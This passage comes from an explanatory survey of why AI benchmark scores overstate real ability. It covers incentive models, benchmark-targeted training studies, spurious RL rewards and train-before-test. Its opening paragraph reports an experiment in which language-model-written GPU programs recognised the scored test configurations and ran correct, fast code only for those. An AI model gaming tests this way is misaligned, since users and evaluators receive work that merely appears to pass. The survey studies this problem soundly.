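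*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports an experiment on repeated selection of this kind. The researchers had three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, write programs for graphics processors. A simple loop kept each new program only if it scored higher than the previous best on a known set of test configurations. Although nobody asked the models to exploit the benchmark, some of the resulting programs checked whether the input was one of the configurations used for scoring. They ran highly tuned code for those configurations and slow or even incorrect code for others.

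The paper also derives the size of the inflation this loop produces, which is on the order of √(k/N), where N is the number of test cases in the pool and k measures how often the search has reused it. Quadrupling the reuse therefore doubles the inflation. The result assumes that programs can recognise individual test cases, as the programs in this search could. It applies less directly to a laboratory choosing between data mixtures, since a mixture can't contain code written for one particular question, but it shows how repeated selection by a correctly computed score can favour solutions that work only on the test.

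### Where a developer puts its effort

Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to spend before a release. A unit of broad work adds 1 point to the benchmark score and 1 point to the model's performance in real use. A unit of narrow work adds 3 points to the score and none to performance in real use.

| Division of effort | Gain in score | Gain in real use |
|---|---|---|
| All broad | 10 | 10 |
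| Half and half | 20 | 5 |
| All narrow | 30 | 0 |

A developer that divides its effort evenly between benchmark-targeted work and broad work gets twice the score gain of one that does only broad work, but half the improvement in real use. Someone who judged the two models by score alone would rank them in the wrong order. A developer can end up dividing its effort this way just by rewarding its teams for the score.

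Economists analyse this problem with multitask principal-agent models, in which one party rewards another for several kinds of work but can measure the results only imperfectly. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply such a model to benchmarks. The designer of a benchmark decides how much each question or task, called an item, counts towards the overall score, and a laboratory then decides how to improve its model. Their formula for the best weights is

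v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | The weight of each item in the published score; v* is the best choice of weights |
| w | The value to society of one more point on each item |
| M | Improvability: how far the item scores move when the laboratory responds to the weights |
| Σ | The noise in the item scores: how much each varies by chance, and which ones vary together |
| r | How strongly the laboratory dislikes risk |

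M is built from two other matrices. Matrix A gives the effect of each activity, such as pretraining or reinforcement learning, on each item, and matrix C gives the cost of those activities. If a is the list of efforts, the total cost is ½aᵀCa, so each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The laboratory weighs its expected score against this cost and the risk of an unlucky result, and its best choice is a = C⁻¹Aᵀv. The expected item scores are then Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. The designer anticipates this response and chooses the weights that give society the most value, net of the cost of the effort and the burden of the risk.

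For a single item with improvability x and noise variance s, the best weight is xw/(x + rs). Suppose w and r both equal 1. An item that is easy to improve and has a stable score (x = 4, s = 1) gets a weight of 0.8. An item that is hard to improve and has an erratic score (x = 1, s = 4) gets only 0.2, even though society values the two equally. The designer should start from what society values and then reduce the weight of items on which effort is unlikely to raise the score reliably, because a cautious laboratory won't put much effort into them anyway.

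Most benchmarks average their items with equal weight. To see what this encourages, Haupt and colleagues estimated the cheapest way to improve a small model on each item in a collection of standard tests. The cheapest method was supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) for half of the items, reinforcement learning for a third, and pretraining for only 14%. Equal weighting would therefore encourage laboratories to use fine-tuning, regardless of the value of the items it improves.

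In the model, society's benefit depends only on the item scores, so a point is worth the same however the laboratory gained it. The model can represent a benchmark that tests the wrong things or weights them wrongly, but it cannot represent the narrow work in the example above, which raises the score without improving real use. Reweighting the items would not solve that problem, because the narrow work raises the same items as the broad work.

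### Competition between developers

Developers also respond to one another. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen et al. (2026) model benchmarking as a game in which a designer chooses how to test models and several developers then compete. Each model has a hidden quality, and its developer can raise its score above that quality by spending on benchmark-specific improvements. They prove that under current benchmarks this competition has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

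Raman and colleagues give a simple example in which two developers compete and a small lead makes winning very likely. If the developers are level, each gains by spending a little more than the other. A developer that has fallen behind does best either to overtake its rival or to stop spending. If it stops, the leader cuts back too. Overtaking then becomes worthwhile again, so their spending never settles.

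Chen et al. also find conditions under which the competition ranks models by their hidden quality, and they argue that benchmarks need not create bad incentives, even if current ones do. Their game-theoretic model assumes that spending on the benchmark adds nothing to quality, but one would need to measure whether this is true in practice. If training on benchmark-like tasks carries over well to other work, the competition is much less wasteful than their model implies.

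A designer could also keep the test tasks secret. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study a developer that maximizes its expected score. They prove that a benchmark that publishes a fixed set of tasks and omits some that matter to society cannot guarantee that the developer will build the model that is best for society, even if no test question leaks. If the designer instead picks tasks at random from a private collection, the developer has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, including useful ones the designer may not have thought of.

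Keeping test tasks secret helps less as the developer sees more of them. Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting loss that is proportional to n/(n + F), where n is the number of test tasks the developer has seen and F is the number of all possible tasks. If F is 1,000 and a weekly ranking reveals 20 tasks at a time, this fraction is 0.02 after one week and 0.51 after a year. The limit describes the worst case, so the true loss may be far smaller. Showing fewer tasks each week would slow the leakage but make the scores noisier. In the model, the lasting remedy is to keep adding kinds of task that the benchmark had missed.

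Heiner estimates that a benchmark of 1,000 new programming tasks would cost $15 million if each took an engineer 60 hours, plus $5 million a year to replace the third that better models had made too easy. His employer sells this kind of work, but most academic groups couldn't afford even a much lower figure. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that private producers will spend too little on keeping benchmarks accurate because they receive only a fraction of the benefit to everyone else. Old public benchmarks therefore stay in use, and developers have plenty of time to learn what raises scores on them.

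### Reputation and repeat customers

Companies that use a model every day will notice if it can't do the work, and they can leave, so a developer has a commercial reason to care about more than scores. The example of the 10 units of effort can show how strong this pressure has to be to favor broad work. Let a point of benchmark score be worth s to the developer, through publicity and investment, and let a point of real use be worth u, through customers who stay. A unit of broad work is then worth s + u, and a unit of narrow work is worth 3s, so broad work is worth more if u is greater than 2s. That may well be true for a developer that depends on renewed contracts, but it may not be for one that needs to impress investors next month.

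Customers can switch to other developers' models. Raman and colleagues examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers its customers used, a measure that accounts for market share, rose 2.7-fold. About 70% of the traffic went to models rated within 150 points of the leader on LM Arena, so usage is associated with the preferences of people who have compared the models' answers. This doesn't show that customers punish inflated scores on other benchmarks, and some may have chosen a model because of its ranking.

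*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which customers can react this way. Six developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, and the simulation also includes investors, a regulator and the media. Each developer has true abilities in six areas, including coding, communication and safety. Benchmark scores influence which model customers adopt, but customers' satisfaction depends on the model's true abilities in the areas they need, and dissatisfied customers can switch. Developers don't know exactly how a benchmark weights the six areas and learn from the scores they receive.

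Gaps between scores and satisfaction still appeared. When the designers of the simulated benchmarks kept their tasks and weights private, the gap shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few. These results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. The researchers made the benchmarks weight reasoning and coding more heavily than customers did, and they let published scores rise but never fall, which adds some of the selection effect described above. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. It can't measure the gap in the real market, but it does show that dissatisfied customers don't necessarily remove the gap.

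Penalties for training on benchmark data would deter developers only if detection were likely. The appendix to *Gaperon* models developers who decide how much of this data to include in training. Each gains in proportion to its lead over the others, and loses from the damage to its model's general ability and from the risk of detection. The gain from adding a little more benchmark data is the same whatever rivals do, so each developer's best choice doesn't depend on theirs. If the gain outweighs the losses, all of them include the data, their advantages cancel out, and only the losses remain. A high enough chance of detection makes it better for each developer to leave the data out. But the risk of detection hardly affects a developer that trains on newly made tasks in the style of a benchmark.

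Reputation therefore works best against the extreme case in the example, where a model gains 30 points in score and none in use. A model that gains 20 points in score and 5 in use is still better than its predecessor, so its customers have little reason to leave unless a rival offers them more. If every developer inflates its scores by a similar amount, customers can still choose the right model, but everyone overestimates how much the models have improved. Journalists, investors and officials often have only the published scores to judge by, and if they are disappointed, it is long after the release.

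## Experiments that aim training at a benchmark

The argument's third premise is that little of what a model learns on the chosen tasks carries over to others. Researchers can test this by aiming a model's training at a benchmark and then measuring the model on other tasks.

### Choosing pretraining text that resembles a benchmark

Developers collect far more web text than they want to train on, so they filter it. They often judge a filter by the benchmark scores of the models trained on what it keeps. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple made this target explicit. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), keeps the web pages that most resemble a benchmark's questions. It has three steps:

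1. **Embed.** An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers did this for more than 14,000 examples from the benchmarks' training splits and for a sample of 10 million web documents.
2. **Score.** For each benchmark example, they ranked the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score was its best rank in any of these lists, so a page that closely matched one question beat a page that vaguely resembled many.
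3. **Classify.** They trained a small, fast program to predict which documents would score in the top 10%. They then ran it on the whole collection and kept the highest-scoring tenth of the text.

The pages this procedure selects are not copies of the questions. Even the top-ranked documents scored only about 0.5 for similarity to their closest benchmark example, where identical texts would score 1. The researchers also searched their main collection, DCLM-RefinedWeb, and removed passages that matched test questions.

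The researchers trained more than 500 models, the largest using about a thousand times as much computing as the smallest. They targeted a group of ten well-known benchmarks they call Core, which includes MMLU and covers general knowledge, common sense and language understanding. To reach a given average score on Core, models trained on BETR's selection needed only about 55% as much computing as models trained with DCLM-Baseline, a leading filter.

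The researchers then trained larger models, with 7 billion parameters (weights), on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They tested these models on Core and 39 other benchmarks.

| How the researchers chose the text | Average on the 10 Core benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| BETR, aimed at the 10 | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

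Compared with the standard filter, aiming at the ten benchmarks raised the score on them by 1.7 points and lowered the score on the other 39 by 2.1. The model with the highest score on Core had the lowest score on the other benchmarks. Repeating the experiment with a different collection of web text produced the same reversal.

This result is stronger than premise 3 requires, since the premise needs only a smaller gain on other tasks and here there was a loss. But a filter keeps a fixed amount of text, so every page it selects for one purpose displaces a page that might have served another. Some loss on other tasks is therefore almost unavoidable with this method. The comparison was also with a model trained on text from another good filter, whose creators had refined it by testing candidates against benchmarks, so the loss doesn't show that the model became worse than one trained on unfiltered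 text.

Aiming at a single benchmark had a much larger effect. The next table compares a model aimed only at HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, with one aimed at all ten Core benchmarks. These training runs were shorter, at 140 billion tokens.

| Benchmark | Aimed at HellaSwag alone | Aimed at all ten |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 59.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 82.0 | 81.3 |
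| ARC-Easy (school science) | 74.1 | 79.7 |
| MMLU | 28.7 | 48.9 |
| TriviaQA | 15.6 | 40.4 |
| Average of all ten | 54.1 | 62.3 |

The HellaSwag model gained 1.6 points on its target and lost 20 on MMLU, where guessing would score 25. Its average was also below the 56.0 from short runs with no filtering, so this time the narrow target left the model worse off overall. It stayed strong on PIQA, which also tests common sense. Other targets also helped with related tests. Aiming at ARC-Easy helped with other knowledge tests, for example, and a model aimed at WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, did as well on the language test Lambada as the model aimed at Lambada itself. How well learning carries over seems to depend on how closely the tasks are related, a factor missing from premise 3's general claim that carry-over is weak.

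The researchers also checked whether the gains came from test questions. The average score on Core was 62.3 when they aimed at the benchmarks' training splits and 62.4 when they aimed at the test splits. Searching for copied test passages also made almost no difference, with scores of 62.3 with the search and 62.5 without it. A developer could therefore remove every test question from its data and still get almost all the benefit of aiming at the benchmark.

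### When aiming at benchmarks carries over

Benchmark-targeted training can also improve a model more broadly. The model aimed at the 39 other benchmarks scored 65.0 on Core, which its training had not targeted, compared with 63.3 for a model trained on unfiltered text. The model trained with the standard filter scored 0.2 points lower than the targeted model, a difference too small to mean much.

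The variety of benchmarks seems to explain the result. In the shorter runs, the researchers aimed training at a growing number of the 39 benchmarks. Going from one benchmark to five made no difference to the Core average, but after that it rose steadily as they added more. Aiming at all 39 gave an average of 60.9. Selecting text that resembled Wikipedia gave 55.9, and selecting text that resembled the code on GitHub gave 52.3, which was worse than no filtering.

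This supports Patel's first remedy, widening the range of tasks, but suggests that the range has to be very wide. The model aimed at Core did worse on other tasks than a model trained with the standard filter, even though Core has ten benchmarks that test several different abilities, and many developers judge their models on fewer. Aiming at the 39 benchmarks barely raised the score on them, to 46.4 compared with 46.3, even though the researchers had included their test questions among the targets. When a target is broad enough, fitting the training to it may bring little gain.

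It would also be hard to tell these models apart by examining their training text. The two BETR selections shared 47% of their documents but produced models with different strengths. The selection aimed at the 39 benchmarks shared only 32% with the standard filter's selection, but the resulting models performed almost identically.

### Reinforcement learning on the training split and the test split

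BETR concerns pretraining, whereas Sutskever's explanation was about reinforcement learning (RL). In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared RL on a benchmark's training split with RL on its test split. (This is not the group that wrote *Leaderboard Incentives*.) They used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on the training questions and another on the test questions, then tested both copies on the test questions.

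They call the relative difference in accuracy the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG), because the copy that has seen the test acts as an oracle:

OPG = (A_test − A_train) / A_test

A_test is the accuracy of the copy trained on the test questions, and A_train is the accuracy of the copy trained on the training questions. The larger model's results were as follows.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before RL | After RL on training questions | After RL on test questions | OPG |
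|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (competition mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (Spanish medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Seeing the test questions beforehand gave almost no advantage. The advantage stayed below 2% when Chen and colleagues tried a different RL method, a model from Meta's Llama family, and benchmarks of logic, medicine and general question-answering.

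Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish real generalisation from pattern matching. But a small gap could also be a sign of good learning, just as a student who practises on half of a question bank and does equally well on the other half has learned something about the subject. If the model had memorised answers, the copy trained on the test questions should have been far ahead. That copy still got 26% of the MATH problems wrong after training on them, so the model evidently memorised very little from this kind of training.

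The gap doesn't resolve the disagreement, which is about what to call the learning. It does show, as BETR did for pretraining, that a developer can get the full increase in score without using the test questions. But a score on the test split can't show whether the model's new skill extends to other kinds of questions.

Chen and colleagues contrast these results with supervised fine-tuning, which produced a gap of 35% on MATH. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% before any training, 42.0% after fine-tuning on worked solutions to the training questions, and 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test questions. Fine-tuning lowered the score in both cases, which weakens the comparison because the large gap may reflect a poor training procedure.

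When trained on only a tenth of the HeadQA training questions, the model scored 72.9%, achieving about 90% of the gain it made with all of them. It probably learned to handle this kind of exam, and so to make better use of medical knowledge it already had, since so few questions seem unlikely to have taught it that much medicine.

### Shifted, harder and altered problems

To see how far the learning carried over to other problems, Chen and colleagues trained the two Qwen models on 2,000 very similar mathematics problems. They then used an embedding model to sort about 43,000 other problems into five groups by their distance from the training problems, and tested the models on 80 problems from each group. The table shows how much each model's accuracy changed after this training.

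| Distance from the training problems | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 points | +7.25 points |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

For the larger model, about 69% of the gain on the closest problems carried over to the third group and 17% to the fourth. A reader who used the gain on the closest group to predict the gain on the fourth would expect 7 points and see about 1. This is direct evidence for premise 3 in reinforcement learning, and all the problems were still mathematics problems.

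Chen and colleagues overstate the evidence when they describe the losses in the farthest group as a collapse below the untrained model. Each group has 80 problems, and the losses amount to three problems for the smaller model and two for the larger. The steady decline across the five groups in both models is more convincing than these final losses. The problems in the distant groups may also be harder or have a different format, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of distance.

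In a second test, Chen and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty. They trained a separate copy of each Qwen model on each level and tested the copies on new problems from all five. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 22.5% of the hardest new problems before training, 32.5% after training on the easiest level, and 47.5% after training on the hardest level.

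In Chen and colleagues' results, training on easy problems did carry over to hard ones, though much less than training on hard problems did. The researchers nonetheless conclude that it fails to carry over. The 7-billion-parameter model hardly changed in either case. It solved 50% of the hardest problems before training, 50% after training on the easiest level and 52.5% after training on the hardest. Each level had only 40 problems, so the 2.5-point gain is a single problem. The researchers also chose which checkpoints to keep by their scores on this same test, which adds some of the selection effect described earlier.

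For the third test, the researchers changed a rule of mathematics and stated the new rule in the problem. One example puts addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, and asks for the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under the new rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The model answered 1, which is correct only under the usual order of operations. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

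These results show that the models often fall back on familiar rules, but not that reinforcement learning caused this. Chen and colleagues don't report how the models scored on the altered problems before that training. The original models might have done equally badly, or worse.

### Gains from random rewards

The experiments so far rest on the assumption that a higher score after RL reflects something the model learned from the rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several different rewards, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

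| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the model itself gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards, assigned by coin toss, contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The effect was much weaker on new problems. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 edition, whose questions were newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards on MATH-500,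 and some got worse.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of the training method that limits how far an update can change each token's probability. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so the pushes normally cancel out. But if the probability has already fallen below a lower limit, clipping blocks further downward pushes and lets upward ones through. If it has risen above an upper limit, clipping blocks further upward pushes and lets downward ones through.

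Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with limits 20% below and above a token's old probability. If that probability was 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and corrections in the two directions balance. If it was 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies, and only the upward correction remains. Over many updates, the model becomes more likely to do whatever it already tended to do.

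Shao and colleagues identified one such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers on MATH-500 were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, so it strengthened an existing tendency that happened to work well.

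Wu and colleagues proposed instead that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was newer than the model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word.

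Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on arithmetic problems they had generated at random, so the problems could not have been leaked. Rewards for correct answers steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance. They conclude that random rewards had raised the MATH-500 score by prompting the model to recall memorised answers.

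The evidence that Qwen had memorised many of these problems is strong, but it is less certain that memorisation explains the gains, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than age. They are long strings of arithmetic with no words to interpret, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. A habit such as writing code might help less on them even if the model had never seen MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internals for evidence of recall and reports that particular layers switch it from reasoning to memorised answers. But it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so it partly assumes what it sets out to explain.

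Some of the gain may have come from how the researchers measured the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported much lower starting scores than the models achieve in standard tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. Wu and colleagues similarly found that changing the prompt format, without any training, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B much of the same improvement.

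### Later replies

The most recent reply shows that leaked problems can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, on newly generated arithmetic problems. It compared a checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining with one trained on another 5 billion tokens of carefully chosen, partly task-focused text, which was only about 0.1% more text than the first checkpoint had seen.

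Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on the same sets of saved answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set. The earlier checkpoint started at 2.5% accuracy and gained 0.6 or 2.9 points on average, depending on the set of answers. The later one started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 or 13.7 points. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference in gains must come from the checkpoints.

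The best results from the 16 runs are far more striking than the averages. With one set of answers, the later checkpoint scored 80.0% in its best run, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the text of each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. One OLMo-2 checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. The model improved at mathematics without valid training problems or meaningful rewards, apparently because the instruction was enough to bring out behaviour it had learned earlier.

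Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether clipping provides a useful learning signal. Another proposal is that random rewards do less damage to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Mao and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It finds that the studies agree, however, that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

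A model's score can rise a great deal after RL even though the rewards taught it nothing about the subject, which is the main lesson for premise 3. The training may only have helped the model follow the expected format, use a good habit more often or recall an answer. Such changes can still improve the model by making it use what it knows more reliably, and users may benefit if their requests resemble the training prompts. But the gain depends on earlier training and on the form of the question, so it may not appear on tasks of another form.

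### What small models can show about frontier training

The models scored in this section have about 8 billion parameters or fewer and are far weaker than the best current systems. Researchers can train many copies of a small model and change one thing at a time, so these experiments can show that aiming training at a benchmark causes its score to rise faster than performance elsewhere. Outsiders can't establish this by observing a finished commercial model. The experiments can't show how large the difference is in the best systems.

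Training may carry over better in larger models. In the test with five groups of problems, the 7-billion-parameter model was still improving at distances where the 3-billion-parameter model had stopped, although two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. BETR also worked best with looser filters as computing budgets grew, which leaves more room for text unrelated to the benchmark. Small models did best on the closest-matching 3% of the text, while the researchers estimate that models with a thousand times as much computing would do best on the top 30%.

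Leading laboratories also train on a much wider range of tasks than 2,000 similar mathematics problems. In this respect, their training is closer to that of the BETR model aimed at 39 benchmarks, which did well on tasks it wasn't aimed at. But if they choose their RL environments with a limited set of prominent benchmarks in mind, their training is closer to that of the model aimed at Core, which did well on ten varied tests and worse on the rest.

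The amount of reinforcement learning could also change the result, in either direction. Shao and colleagues suggest that RL mainly brings out abilities a model already has, but they limit this claim to the amounts of computing that open-source projects use. Laboratories that use far more computing may teach their models new skills, which could carry over more widely than a habit or a format. But they also give their models far more practice on the chosen tasks, which could widen the gap between those tasks and everything else. Their models would then resemble the student in Sutskever's comparison who practised for 10,000 hours.

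## Separating familiarity with a test from ability

Researchers trained the models in those experiments themselves, so they knew how much practice each one had received. Comparing finished models is harder because developers rarely publish their training data, and two scores don't show how much of the difference comes from practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice. They compare this to the response to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

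To separate familiarity with a test from ability, a tester can fine-tune every model on the same large set of example tasks before running the benchmark. Models that have had little practice with such tasks should gain more than those that have had plenty. If one model's lead disappears, that lead probably came from earlier practice.

### The study of 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. They chose this date because developers began in late 2023 to report practices that may amount to training on the test task. For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data (requests with model answers) in pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question-answering. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January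 2024 hardly changed the results.

A newer model may score higher simply because its developer used more computing power, so the researchers compared models at equal compute. They estimated a model's pretraining compute, in arithmetic operations, as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The newer Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it comes to 7.2 × 10²³, almost the same. They then fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

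A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The model's accuracy on the benchmark |
| C | Its pretraining compute |
| c_e | The point on the log-compute scale at which models begin to do better than guessing |
| α | How fast accuracy rises with log C beyond that point |
| N | 1 if the model was trained after November 2023, and 0 if before |
| θ | The average advantage of newer models at equal compute |
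| r | The accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU |
| ε | Random noise |

In the equation, θ is the difference in predicted accuracy between an older and a newer model with the same compute. The researchers estimated it at 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned all 56 models, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections for GSM8K. Afterwards, newer and older models differed by only 0.5 points on each benchmark, with the older models slightly ahead on MMLU, and neither difference was statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, and some whose scores had been no better than guessing improved by more than 10 points.

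AI was still improving, since scores rose steeply with compute even after the common fine-tuning, and developers were using more compute. But after the fine-tuning, newer models' improvement on the best score available at each level of compute was only between a fifth and a sixth as large as it had seemed before. The fine-tuning also moved models up or down the MMLU ranking by 4.8 places on average, and in one case by 16.

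Practice also lowered the scale at which models began to do better than guessing. Before fine-tuning, the older models reached this point on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice questions, they reached it at 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as many. Researchers call a sudden rise in performance with scale "emergence", and some of it may reflect the size at which a model learns to handle a question format without being taught.

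### Two checks

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first tried to reproduce the newer models' advantage by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice data and comparing them with the originals. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. The researchers expected this larger lead because probably not every newer model had been trained on such data. When they fine-tuned both the copies and the originals further, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

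This shows that practice can produce a lead of the right size, and that giving all the models the same fine-tuning can remove a lead known to come from practice. The newer models' lead closely resembles the one produced by practice, though this doesn't prove that it arose in the same way. The researchers trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only their compute and score. It was right 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K. When they replaced the older models with practised copies, its accuracy fell to about 52% on both, little better than chance.

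In the second check, the researchers tested whether the newer models had memorised test questions, using ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions) and HellaSwag. Testers normally score both in the "cloze" format. They give the model each question without a list of options, compute the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation, and take the most probable one as its answer. In MMLU's multiple-choice format, the model sees all four options with their letters and has to pick one. The researchers tested the models on the same questions in both formats.

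| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after common fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

A model that had memorised the answers should have an advantage in either format, but the newer models had one only in multiple choice. In the reverse experiment, the researchers converted MMLU to the cloze format, and the newer models' advantage fell from 6.8 points to a statistically insignificant 0.8. They conclude that newer models scored higher on MMLU largely because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they knew more. The models might still have memorised questions together with their lettered options, but practice with the format is a simpler explanation.

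GSM8K has no answer options to remove, so this check covers only the smaller of the two original advantages.

### Harder benchmarks and later models

The most recent of these models dates from June 2024, and none comes close to the best current systems. The researchers also tested the 56 models on five harder benchmarks, using the same practice data as before.

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage before common fine-tuning | After |
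|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options) | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest MATH problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Hugging Face chose GPQA and MuSR for its leaderboard partly because contamination seemed unlikely. Newer models still had an advantage on these benchmarks, and practice removed it. So keeping test questions out of the training data evidently doesn't make models equally prepared.

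The remaining advantages on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 are statistically significant. They may be real improvements, or the practice may not have suited these tests. Most of the practice questions had four options, so the models had little practice choosing the letters E to J. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options per question, the advantage fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

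The study also covered 36 models post-trained to follow instructions or chat. Giving them all the same fine-tuning reduced the newer models' advantage from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU, and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K. The initial gaps were smaller than for base models, perhaps because instruction data usually includes some benchmark material.

Two studies from 2026 apply the remedy to somewhat later models, including Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Neither evaluates a leading commercial system.

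### Train-before-test and the agreement between rankings

Benchmarks often rank models in different orders, even when they test the same subject, although the rankings should roughly agree if the benchmarks measure a general ability. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) investigated whether the rankings differ because some models have had more practice for a given benchmark than others. They used 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that came with training data. In a procedure they called train-before-test, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all.

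They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which considers every possible pair of models and checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ measures how closely two benchmarks agree in ranking models. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When models were tested without first being given the same practice, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With the same practice, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

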